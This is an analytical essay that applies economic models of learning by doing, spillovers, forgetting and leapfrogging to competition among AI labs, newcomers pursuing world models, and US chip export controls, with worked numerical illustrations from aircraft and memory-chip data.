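# Leapfrogging and Learning by Doing: What Growth and Trade Models Imply for AI Labs

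## AI labs, technical paradigms and learning curves

Economists use the term "learning by doing" when productivity rises as a by-product of producing or using a technology. An aircraft factory, for example, needs less labour for its hundredth airframe than for its first. Growth and trade economists have used the idea to explain why some countries stay ahead for decades and why some later lose the lead to a less experienced rival. A similar problem now arises among AI companies, whose systems help with the research that goes into the next systems. At the leading companies, that research centres on one kind of system, the large language model. If a lab's AI makes it much faster at improving language models, can a newcomer that works on a different kind of AI still overtake it?

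People in the industry disagree about whether the leading labs will stay ahead. AIwire (2023), citing TechCrunch, reported that a pitch deck from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a country's temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. Yann LeCun, by contrast, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs because he believes language models are the wrong approach. His company raised 890 million euros when it had about twelve employees, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. Neither the deck nor the funding round is much evidence about who will win, because Anthropic wrote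 the deck to raise money and the round reflects investors' hopes.

### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its day and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Their main product is the large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer. Training starts with pretraining, a long stage on internet text, and later stages shape how the model answers questions and solves problems.

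Labs have many more chips than they need to train their headline models, as Amodei explains in the same essay. They use the rest to develop ideas and to train larger models that are not yet ready or took more than one try. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide the work of developing models between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments in which models train.

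Automated research is AI research and development in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments. Toner and colleagues define it more loosely, to include any use of AI that speeds up AI research. The stricter sense matters more for a newcomer's chances, because a system that has learned which experiments tend to succeed may have learned this for only one kind of model, whereas a coding assistant saves engineers time on any project. Labs have already automated some of the engineering. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

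Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought Research, argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that full automation might extend a lab's lead. He thinks perhaps only a double-digit number of top human researchers drive the biggest advances today. A lab whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, so it would gain experience far faster than a rival with a human staff, at least until it ran short of chips for experiments. Davidson considers that shortage the strongest objection to his scenario.

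### Inside a paradigm and between paradigms

A paradigm is a family of AI methods within which experience accumulates, such as large language models built on transformers. Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) brought the term into the economics of innovation. In trade economics, *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) makes a similar distinction between "normal" technical change, the gradual improvement of methods within a well-understood framework, and breakthroughs that require a country to start over.

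In Amodei's version of this for AI, most progress comes from spending more on the same kind of model. In his made-up numbers, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Labs also keep finding ideas that make training more efficient, and one that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Larger models and cheaper ones are both improvements within a paradigm, however impressive the results. Occasionally, labs change what they scale up, which Amodei calls a paradigm shift.

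Amodei's own example shows how hard it is to distinguish a new paradigm from an addition to the old one. In 2024 labs began to use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make language models work through problems in intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Amodei calls the method a new paradigm. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), describes the same change more modestly, as a "new major stage" to add to the existing mix.

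For a newcomer, the useful test of a new paradigm is how much of the old experience kept its value. Amodei calls reasoning training a new paradigm, but his own description undercuts that by this test. Reasoning training starts from an ordinary pretrained model, and he wrote that in early 2025 several companies could do it cheaply as long as that model was strong. A firm with no experience in language models would have gained very little from the change. Reasoning models therefore belong inside the language-model paradigm, or at most at its edge, though anyone who defines a paradigm by what the labs are scaling will disagree.

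World models are a better candidate. Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, describe them as foundation models that approximate the physics of how objects and humans interact with their surroundings. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a survey by the investor Radical Ventures of new labs that each pursue one technical approach, explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text, while a world model predicts the next state of an environment. Fortune (2026) quotes LeCun's view that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Besides AMI Labs, the newcomers include World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024 to give AI a better sense of three-dimensional space. The break with language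 models is probably incomplete, because world models also need chips, data and people who know how to train large networks, and the established labs have plenty of all three.

### The learning curve

Economists usually measure a producer's experience stock, the accumulated past output or use from which it has learned, by cumulative output. In 1936 Theodore Wright conjectured that the cost of making a given model of airplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number built so far, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer summarise him. In symbols:

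c(Q) = c₁Q⁻ᵇ

Here Q is the experience stock, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies unit cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. For Wright's airplanes it was 20%, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), which makes b about 0.322. GAO's *Unit Formulation*, a page of guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example at the same rate. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the third $702 and the fourth $640. (Cost estimators call this an 80% curve, after the share of the cost that remains.)

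The formula also gives the advantage of an experienced producer over an inexperienced one. Take two producers with the same c₁ and the same b, one of which has eight times the other's experience. Eight is three doublings, so at a 20% learning rate

c(8Q) / c(Q) = 8⁻ᵇ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

and the leader's unit cost is about 51% of its rival's. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any lab. At a 10% learning rate the same eightfold lead would put the leader's cost at 73% of its rival's. Only the ratio of the two stocks matters: a lead of 8 units to 1 gives the same percentage advantage as a lead of 8,000 to 1,000. To keep that advantage, the leader has to go on producing eight times as much as its rival.

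Wright's formula describes a correlation, but the name "learning curve" implies causation. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to use the name for his result. Governments have nonetheless often read the relationship as causal and subsidised production to bring an industry's costs down. But output often grows at a fairly steady exponential rate, so cumulative output grows exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that a fall in cost that comes from experience is then hard to distinguish from one that simply comes with time.

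AI raises the same difficulty. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. As an illustration, if all of that came from learning at Wright's rate of 20% per doubling of experience, the labs' experience would have had to grow about 74-fold a year, because cutting cost to a quarter takes a little over six doublings. Either labs learn more steeply than aircraft plants did, or much of the fall has other sources, such as better chips and ideas that depend little on accumulated output. Some energy models treat learning from research separately from learning by doing, but the two are hard to separate at a lab, where research is so much of the activity.

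*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that the learning curve holds only for technologies already on the market, and that costs may even rise with time before then. A new paradigm without a commercial product may not have a learning curve yet, so nobody can use one to judge its prospects.

### Who benefits from experience

An experience stock protects its owner only to the extent that rivals cannot learn from it. A spillover is learning that one producer gains from another's experience. When DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, found cheaper ways to train its V3 model, Amodei expected American labs to apply whatever they had not already discovered. It is less clear whether DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 involved a spillover. R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI released a preview, but DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's example or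 worked out the method alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and includes an ideal case of open release, in which each lab's research advances every lab's frontier. Real releases fall short of this because they come with a lag and labs keep some of their research private.

Spillovers also affect producers' choices. External learning benefits a whole country or industry, so no single firm counts those benefits when it decides what to do. Brezis and colleagues illustrate it with Alfred Marshall's 1890 description of a district where everyone follows the same skilled trade. One man starts a new idea, his neighbours take it up and add to it, and the secrets of the trade are "as it were in the air". A firm in such a district has little reason to struggle with a clumsy new technique so that the district can learn from it.

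When learning is internal, the firm keeps the benefits and can plan for them. A lab that finds a way to halve its training costs and keeps it secret can weigh the savings on all its later models against the cost of the experiments. It may then accept a loss now on a method it expects to master. Labs publish some findings and keep others secret, so their learning is partly external and partly internal, and the mix can differ between labs.

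Spillovers carry experience between producers, while transfer is the share of experience with an old technology that remains useful in a new one. Transfer was high when labs took up reasoning models, because they started from a good pretrained model. Brezis and Krugman (1993), in *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, assume no transfer, so the old centres' experience is irrelevant to the new technology. The old centres keep the old technology because they are more efficient with it, while new centres with lower rents and wages adopt the new one. In a hypothetical intermediate case, a lab with eight units of experience and a transfer of one quarter would enter the next paradigm with two units, while a newcomer would have none.

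### Catching up, overtaking and leapfrogging

Catching up means narrowing the gap in the same technology. Suppose again that the learning rate is 20%, and that the leader has built eight units and the follower one. If each builds eight more, the totals become 16 and 9, and the leader's unit cost goes from 51% to 83% of the follower's. DeepSeek's V3 was a case of catching up. Amodei, who competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips, judged it close to American models seven to ten months older.

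A follower overtakes within a technology when it passes the leader while using the same technology. In the example, it would have to build faster than the leader. If it built 16 more units while the leader built eight more, it would have built 17 in total and the leader 16. A young company that trained a better language model than OpenAI's would have overtaken OpenAI in this sense.

A follower leapfrogs the leader when it adopts a new technology first and uses it to pass the leader. The new technology has its own c₁ and b, and the leader's stock of experience counts there only to the extent that it transfers, so the follower's shorter experience with the old technology is less of a handicap. Brezis and colleagues give the example of the 18th-century English, who moved into cotton spinning while the richer Dutch kept to shipping, banking and trade. AMI Labs would leapfrog the established labs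 if its world models came to outperform their language models before those labs switched to world models.

In some growth and trade models, including those of Robert Lucas and Alwyn Young, experience with a technology makes the leader improve faster than its rivals, so its lead widens and locks in. In others, such as the model of Brezis and colleagues, that experience makes a new technology unattractive to the leader, so a follower adopts it first and leapfrogs the leader.

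## How learning by doing locks in a lead

Growth economists long explained much of the rise in productivity by adding a time trend to their equations. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and proposed experience as the cause. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which went 15 years without new investment while output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year, or about a third in all. The equipment and presumably the methods had stayed the same, so Arrow credited the workers' experience. His growth model measures experience by cumulative investment, so each new machine benefits from what people learned with the earlier ones.

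Arrow's model has only one economy, so it has no leader. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) compares three models of growth, including one with two goods in which countries acquire specialised skills through learning by doing. A country's skill at making a good grows in proportion to the share of its workforce that makes it, and making one good builds skill faster than making the other. Once trade opens, each country specialises in the good at which it is already relatively skilled. Its skill there keeps growing while its other skill stands still, so it has less and less reason to switch. Suppose skill starts at the same level in both industries and grows 4% a year in one and 1% in the other. After 25 years, skill in the first will be about twice that in the second. In Lucas's model, the country with the faster-growing skill pulls ahead in income only if buyers readily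 substitute its good for the other, because the price of its good falls as output expands.

### Krugman's limit on the lead

Lucas lets a country's skill grow for ever and lets none of it reach other countries. Spillovers between countries change the result a good deal, and Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, built them into a model of trade. Each country's experience stock in an industry is its own past output plus a fraction d of the other country's. If Q is the home country's cumulative output and Q* the foreign country's, the two stocks are

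K = Q + dQ*

K* = Q* + dQ

and productivity is the stock raised to a power:

A = Kᵇ and A* = (K*)ᵇ

The exponent b has the same meaning here as in Wright's formula, because productivity is the inverse of the labour needed per unit. No learning spills over between countries when d = 0, and both countries learn equally from every unit when d = 1, whichever country made it.

The spillover makes a large lead in output much less valuable. Take a leader that has made eight units and a follower that has made one, with b = 0.3, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 19%. With no spillover the leader is 87% more productive. With d = 0.5 the stocks are 8.5 and 5, and the leader is only 17% more productive. (All the numerical examples of Krugman's model in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

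Now let the home country make the whole world supply of the good from here on. Q grows without limit while Q* stays where it is, so both of the terms in Q* eventually become negligible:

K / K* = (Q + dQ*) / (Q* + dQ) → 1/d

A / A* → (1/d)ᵇ

With b = 0.3, the productivity ratio tends to 1.23 if d = 0.5 and to 2.0 if d = 0.1. Even a country that makes everything can't get further ahead than that, because its idle rival keeps learning from it. The lead grows without limit only if d = 0.

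The limit doesn't depend on the speed of production, so a leader that doubles its output approaches the same limit sooner. If this carried over to AI labs, a lab that automated its research would soon reach its maximum lead over rivals working on the same paradigm, and the size of that lead would depend on how much those rivals could learn from the lab. This assumes that d stays constant. A lab that did its research with its own AI and published nothing might also lower d, which would raise the limit.

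Whether the leader also keeps the industry depends on wages. Labour is the only input in the model, so the home country makes the good more cheaply as long as its productivity advantage exceeds its wage premium:

A / A* > W / W*

Making the good raises the leader's relative productivity, so specialisation persists unless the follower's wages are low enough. When half of the leader's experience spills over to the follower (d = 0.5), the leader's productivity advantage never exceeds 23%, and a follower whose wages are 20% lower can eventually undercut it. When only a tenth spills over (d = 0.1), the follower's wages would have to be about half the leader's. Lock-in in Krugman's model is therefore weakest in industries where knowledge spills over easily.

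### How temporary protection can have permanent effects

The same equations give Krugman's best-known result, that a temporary tariff can move an industry permanently. Suppose a foreign country makes the whole supply of a good, and home wages are 70% of foreign wages. With b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, home productivity is half the foreign level, so the good would cost 40% more to make at home, and the home country imports it.

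The government then shuts out imports with a tariff. Home firms make one unit a year for their own market, and foreign firms make three units a year for everyone else. If the foreign country had made 30 units before the tariff, the home stock starts at 3 and grows by 1.3 a year, while the foreign stock starts at 30 and grows by 3.1. After ten years home productivity has risen to 67% of the foreign level. Home firms are still about 5% more expensive, so if the tariff ended then, the industry would disappear and the money spent on it would be wasted. After a little over 17 years home productivity reaches 70%, which exactly offsets the wage difference. If the government removes the tariff in year 18, its firms can undersell foreign firms everywhere and take the world market. The foreign firms stop producing, and home productivity begins to climb towards twice the foreign level.

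Protection makes home customers pay higher prices for 17 years, 40% higher at first, and the model does not guarantee that later gains will repay them. The outcome also depends on the size of the protected market. If home firms could sell only half a unit a year while foreign firms sold three and a half, home productivity would level off at about 65% of the foreign level, and no length of protection would make home firms competitive at these wages.

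The "narrow moving band" in Krugman's title describes industrial policy that protects one industry after another, moving on once each can survive without protection. The other two parts of the title concern the loss of industries. If a country finds oil, or its central bank keeps money tight for some years, its wages and currency may rise against those of its trading partners. Some of its industries then close. Foreign producers gain the experience in the meantime, so the industries may not return when the oil runs out or the currency falls back.

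Firms in this model can't replace the tariff by accepting losses themselves, because the learning is external, meaning that its benefits also go to other firms. If the learning were internal, a firm with patient investors might accept 17 years of losses without a tariff.

### Chip export controls as protection

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, to hold China back. But in Krugman's model, a foreign ban on selling chips to China has the same effect as a Chinese tariff on them, because Chinese buyers turn to Chinese chipmakers, who gain experience they would not otherwise have had. On this argument, the United States is giving Chinese chipmakers temporary protection, and their customers may not return to foreign suppliers after it lifts the ban.

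The restrictions on equipment are the main reason to doubt the analogy. Krugman's protected firms can make as much as their home market will buy, but a chipmaker without the best machines can't. If home firms in the tariff example make only 0.3 units a year instead of one, their productivity levels off at about 61% of the foreign level, short of the 70% they need. If the controls also keep foreign engineers and suppliers away, d may fall, and at d = 0.05 productivity levels off at about 56%. The ban on chips gives Chinese producers a market, but the ban on equipment limits how much of it they can supply. Which ban matters more depends on how much they can make without the best foreign machines.

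The controls count as protection only for the additional Chinese chip output they caused. A fast rise in total output can't by itself show how large that addition is, because Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022 and some of the growth would have come anyway. Labour is the only input in Krugman's model, while much of the cost of a chip plant is machinery, so low wages help a newcomer less than the example implies. The controls could still have a lasting effect that the model leaves out, because Chinese buyers who expect Washington to cut them off again may stay with a domestic supplier even when its chips are worse.

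The controls can also be seen as protection for American AI labs. If Amodei is right that a temporary lead in AI might become durable, a few years of scarce chips in China might give American labs a permanent lead, just as Krugman's tariff gives a country a permanent industry. DeepSeek's progress by early 2025 is some evidence against this, since DeepSeek could learn from the methods American labs had published. The same policy may therefore help Chinese chipmakers gain experience while slowing the Chinese labs that buy from them, and the two effects should be judged on separate evidence.

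### When learning runs out

In Krugman's formula, learning never ends. Each 1% of additional experience raises productivity by the same percentage, although it takes more and more output to add that 1%. Young (1991), in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade*, assumes instead that learning is bounded, so it runs out as a technology nears its productivity ceiling. He cites researchers who found that learning curves eventually go flat. He calls most of the empirical work on learning "remarkably sloppy" because it rarely controls for investment, research or changes in design, and he claims only that there is enough evidence of a plateau to justify modelling one.

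Young suggests that a breakthrough creates a technology with a certain potential, which experience gradually realises. The gains from experience can be larger than those from introducing the technology. He cites John Enos's 1958 study of petroleum refining, in which costs fell by 1.5% a year while companies introduced new processes and by 4.5% a year as they later improved them. But without further breakthroughs, the improvements eventually stop. Young thinks this may be why centuries of practice at farming and crafts did not produce sustained growth before the modern era.

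His model has an endless range of goods in order of technical sophistication, which he indexes by s. Every good has a floor below which the labour needed to make it can't fall, and the floor is lower for more sophisticated goods. A single number, T, summarises how much a country knows. The labour that it needs to make one unit of good s is

a(s) = exp(−s) for goods up to T

a(s) = exp(s − 2T) for goods beyond T

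The country has nothing left to learn about making goods up to T, so each of them is at its lowest possible cost. It is still learning to make goods beyond T, which cost more the further they are from T. Good T is the cheapest. Consumers like variety, so they buy a range of goods, half below T and half above.

Only workers who make goods beyond T add to knowledge, and what they learn lowers the cost of all those goods at once. T rises at a rate equal to the number of these workers. In a country with L workers and no foreign trade, half of them make such goods, so T rises at L/2. As T rises, the country drops its oldest goods and takes up newer ones. Growth can continue forever even though learning in each good eventually stops.

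In Young's model, a leader that has learned all it can about making one good can move on to the next. If it could make only a fixed set of goods, it would eventually stop improving, and any rival that made the same goods would catch up. Trade encourages the leader to move on. The two countries compete hardest over the goods in the middle, which are the least advanced of the leader's and the most advanced of the follower's. The leader has finished learning to make these goods and the follower hasn't. Competition pushes the leader's workers into more sophisticated goods, where they learn, and the follower's workers into simpler goods, where they have nothing left to learn. As a result, the gap usually grows.

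Free trade can stop the follower's learning entirely. Suppose the leader has 60 workers, the follower has 40, and the leader has only a small advantage in knowledge. Without trade, the leader's knowledge would rise at a rate of 30 and the follower's at 20. With free trade, the follower makes no goods beyond its own T, so its knowledge stops rising. Half of all demand, worth the labour of 50 workers, is for goods that the leader is still learning to make, and the leader makes all of them. Its knowledge therefore rises at a rate of 50, which equals the combined rate without trade.

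Between two countries of equal size, even a tiny advantage can lead to a permanent and growing lead. Young gives the example of a temporary subsidy. He agrees with Krugman about that, but their models produce different patterns of trade. Young points out that each country tends to go on making the same things in the models of Krugman and Lucas, while in his own, both countries' products keep changing but the ranking stays the same.

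A large follower can escape. Let L* be the leader's workforce, L the follower's, and m the number of times more productive the leader is at the most advanced goods. When the gap is small and the follower is much the larger country, all of the leader's workers make advanced goods, so the leader's knowledge rises at L*. The follower's rises at (L − mL*)/2. The follower gains on the leader only if

L > (2 + m)L*

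A follower almost level with the leader, so that m is close to 1, therefore needs more than three times as many workers as the leader. If the leader is twice as productive, the follower needs more than four times as many. Young writes of a population "several orders of magnitude" larger, which is more than his equation requires when the gap is small. He also shows that if the initial gap is too wide, a follower can't catch up however large its population, though it may narrow the gap.

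The follower's consumers may not mind being behind, because they buy the leader's goods, which get cheaper as the leader learns. If the leader is a much larger country, they are better off trading with it than they would be alone. But a large follower that can't overtake the leader eventually ends up worse off than if it had learned on its own. Young also speculated about a country in the middle. Competition from poorer countries would push it into a few goods at which it learned very fast, while the poorest countries waited for it to move on. He thought this resembled the rise of South Korea and Taiwan and the later growth of Thailand. He said that his model suggested this result but did not confirm it.

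Applied to the chip controls, Young's model strengthens the case that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. In the example above, a ban on trade would raise the follower's learning from zero to 20 and cut the leader's from 50 to 30. The model also shows why the restrictions on equipment matter so much, because a chipmaker that can make only older generations of chips has little left to learn from making them, with or without foreign competition.

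Two of Young's assumptions strongly favour the leader. The first is that no knowledge passes between countries, so nothing like Krugman's d limits the gap. Young acknowledges that spillovers between countries might change his results. The second is that a next good is always available, and is close enough to the last that experience with one helps with the other. The leapfrogging models describe a leader that has to jump to a distant technology, where its experience is of little use.

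### Firms that compete for experience

Learning is external in Young's model too, whereas AI labs are few and keep some of what they learn to themselves. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, study a market closer to the AI labs' market. Two firms sell somewhat different products to buyers who arrive one at a time. Each firm sets a price without knowing exactly what the next buyer prefers. Only the firm that makes the sale moves down its learning curve.

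When firms learn by doing, a sale is worth more than its price because it lowers the seller's future costs and denies the rival experience that would lower its own. Both firms therefore cut their prices, if necessary below the current cost of production. It isn't obvious which firm will cut further, because the leader has lower costs but the follower may have more to gain from the next sale.

Cabral and Riordan distinguish a weak and a strong form of self-reinforcing dominance. In the weak form, which they call increasing dominance, the leader is more likely than the follower to win the next sale. In the strong form, its chances also improve as its lead grows. They prove that the strong form holds if firms care very little about the future or care about it almost as much as the present. It holds in the first case because firms that ignore the future compete on present costs, and the leader's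 are lower. Between these extremes there is no general result. They construct examples in which neither form holds, even when a firm learns everything it can from just two sales. A leader that has finished learning wants the next sale only for the profit and to keep it from its rival, while a follower one step behind can still lower its own costs by winning it.

Where the strong form holds, both firms would be better off without learning. Each expects the leader to do well, so each cuts prices to win the lead, and together they lose more from low prices than they gain from lower costs. Society still benefits from the learning because buyers get the low prices. A market can therefore move towards dominance by one firm while neither firm makes much money, so early losses are poor evidence that the lead isn't worth having.

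If a firm can save its fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader has a further reason to cut its price, because a rival that falls far enough behind may give up. Cabral and Riordan offer this as a new theory of predatory pricing. So an outsider who sees a lab sell access to its models at a loss can't easily tell whether it is trying to gain experience, drive a competitor out, or both.

The models so far assume that firms never lose experience. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) lets a firm lose experience as well as gain it, as happens when skilled people leave or a production line stands idle. The more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to lose some. Forgetting can preserve the gap between the two firms in this model, even though it cancels part of their learning.

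An example with a bounded learning curve shows why. Suppose costs stop falling after 50 units of experience, and that the leader sells eight units a year and the follower two. Without forgetting, the leader reaches the bottom of the curve in a little over six years and the follower in 25, after which their costs are equal. Now suppose that each firm loses 10% of its accumulated experience every year. Experience would level off when annual losses equal annual sales, at 80 units for the leader and 20 for the follower. The leader would still reach the bottom of the curve, but the follower never would, and at Wright's learning rate its costs would stay about 34% above the leader's permanently.

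The leader has a reason to keep the follower behind. If firms forget what they have learned, the leader can cut its price to take sales from the follower, which can erode the follower's experience as well as keep it from growing. If forgetting is very fast, though, neither firm can build up enough experience to dominate. Besanko and colleagues also find that when forgetting is moderate, several outcomes can be possible with the same technology, learning rate and customers. If both firms expect a price war whenever the follower comes close, the follower may not try to catch up, and one firm dominates. If they expect to coexist, they may share the market.

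## What measured learning curves show about transfer and forgetting

In these models, how long a lead lasts depends on the learning rate, how much rivals learn from the leader, how much experience carries over to the next technology, and how fast experience decays. Economists have estimated all of these for factories. Much of the best evidence comes from memory chips, where many firms made nearly identical products, and from a Lockheed airliner with labour records for each plane.

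### Learning from rivals' chips

Early in the production of a new memory chip, as much as 90% of output can be faulty. The faulty share can fall below 10% with experience, because engineers use each production run to adjust the process. In the 1980s, many people accepted that the cost of chips fell by 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced that figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which compared average prices with total output without controlling for anything else.

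For a better estimate they used the quarterly shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a standard type of computer memory, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. They had prices but no costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from a model of competition:

c = p(1 − s/1.8)

Here p is the market price, s is the firm's market share, and 1.8 is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A firm with 18% of the market therefore has a marginal cost equal to 90% of the price. This cost is net of the future savings from what the firm learns by making an extra chip, so a firm may sell below its current cost, as in Cabral and Riordan's model.

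Irwin and Klenow then estimated how much each source of output adds to a firm's experience stock:

E = own output + α × (output of other firms in the same country) + γ × (output of firms abroad)

The learning rate averaged 20%, the same as Wright's for airplanes, and ranged from 14% to 29% across generations. On average α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and the rival's country made no clear difference. Japanese firms learned no faster than the others, though many Americans believed they were better at learning.

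Spillovers of this size add up when a firm has many rivals. Suppose one firm has made 10% of the world's chips and another has made 1%. If a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as a firm's own, the two firms have experience equivalent to making 37% and 30.7% of the world's chips. At a learning rate of 20%, the larger firm's costs are then about 6% lower than the smaller firm's. Without spillovers, its costs would be less than half the smaller firm's.

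The result also weakens Krugman's account of how a country keeps an industry. In his model, firms in a country share all their experience with each other, but only part of it reaches firms abroad. If learning spreads as easily across borders as within them, a lead in experience belongs to a firm rather than its country. A tariff would still help the firms it protects, because they learn most from their own output, but they need it less when learning is largely internal. Irwin and Klenow add that a government that subsidises its own chipmakers is partly paying for foreign firms to learn.

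The spillover estimate is less secure than the learning rate. When Irwin and Klenow changed their assumption about demand within a plausible range, the learning rate hardly changed, but the spillovers varied from about 0.2 to 0.4. They also could not tell how knowledge passed between firms. Some of it may have come through joint ventures or engineers who changed jobs, and firms may have paid for it. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also covers DRAM makers, casts doubt on the learning rate too. It finds less learning once it accounts for firms that make several products, and more learning early in a product's life than later.

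### Do firms forget?

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year of production, took about a sixth as much labour as the first, but the labour needed per plane then rose again. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that Wright's formula fits the first 112 planes well, with a learning rate of 30%, but fits the whole run badly, because in the formula additional output can only lower costs.

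Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed forgot. Its output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company could often not rehire the workers it had laid off in a slump. A union contract made the losses worse. Senior workers had a claim on better jobs that opened up, and in a layoff they could displace junior ones, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them. In his model a fraction of experience disappears every month:

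Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here q is the number of planes completed in a month and δ is the fraction of experience that survives each month. He estimated δ at 0.96, so only 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year was left at the end. The learning rate was 36% for each doubling of the remaining experience, which is harder to achieve than a doubling of cumulative output.

When experience decays this fast, a firm's rate of production matters more than its cumulative output. At a steady rate, the stock of experience levels off at 25 months' output, since 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. A firm that permanently halved its rate would eventually have half the experience and need about 55% more labour per plane. As in Besanko and colleagues' model, a small producer could never catch up with a large one just by producing for longer.

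Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think Benkard overstated the forgetting (described in Clement 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at its maker, McDonnell Douglas, and knew of disruptions that Benkard's data did not record. For example, parts ran short, and airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded aircraft. After accounting for such disruptions, the three economists could explain the MD-80's costs without organisational forgetting. They had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed, but using a substitute measure reduced the estimated role of forgetting there too.

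They also point out that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon fell back. This is weaker evidence than the parts shortages. By Benkard's estimates, a three-month stoppage would destroy about 12% of experience and raise labour per plane by about 8%, so he would predict roughly such a slight increase. The shortages are harder to dismiss because they tend to occur when a company is trying to raise output quickly, as Lockheed was when its labour costs reached their second peak.

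Economists had also reported rapid forgetting in American shipyards during the Second World War. Thompson returned to the original records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much lower rates. Benkard's loss of 39% a year is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range, even for work that depends heavily on individual skill.

A company forgets less if its knowledge stays when workers leave. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) studies a car assembly plant that makes nearly 200,000 cars a year. Average defects halved with every tenfold increase in cumulative output, according to NBER's *Learning by Doing*, a drop of about 19% per doubling. Most of the improvement came early, with defects per car falling by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, according to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn’t*.

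A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had prepared by watching the first shift for a week, yet they began with a lower defect rate than the first shift's. They can't have learned that much by watching, so most of the improvement must have been in the plant's equipment and procedures. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for learning but that most of the knowledge did not stay with them. This is consistent with the plant's use of systems to measure and improve productivity. Such a plant should lose less knowledge than Lockheed did when people leave. It may also be easier to copy, because a rival that obtained the procedures would need less of the workers' skill.

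### What carries over to the next product

American chipmakers feared in the 1980s that losing one generation of memory chips to Japan would leave them without the experience to make the next. Irwin and Klenow tested this by estimating how much experience a firm gained from making a previous-generation chip, as a fraction of what it gained from making a current one. The fraction was 0.36 between 4-kilobit and 16-kilobit chips and 0.13 between 256-kilobit and 1-megabit chips. It was 0.31 between 16-kilobit and 64-kilobit chips, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the other cases, including the two latest generations, transfer was close to zero.

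The industry's history is partly consistent with this. Seven firms entered the market between the 16-kilobit and 64-kilobit generations and five left. But Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold chips in all seven generations, so firms may have carried over some advantage outside the estimates, which measure only what a firm learned from its volume of output. A firm that began a new generation with better research would have had an advantage throughout it, and Irwin and Klenow's method assigns such constant advantages to a separate term. An incumbent could therefore lose nearly all its factory experience in a change of generation and still keep good researchers, customers and money.

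Transfer was much higher between two versions of the same airliner. From 1978 Lockheed built the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the standard version. Benkard estimated that building one version gave 70% of the experience that building the other would have given. The first L-1011-500 needed about 25% more labour than a standard plane would have at that point. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit on the transfer between two different aircraft.

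*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and is lost when the process moves elsewhere.

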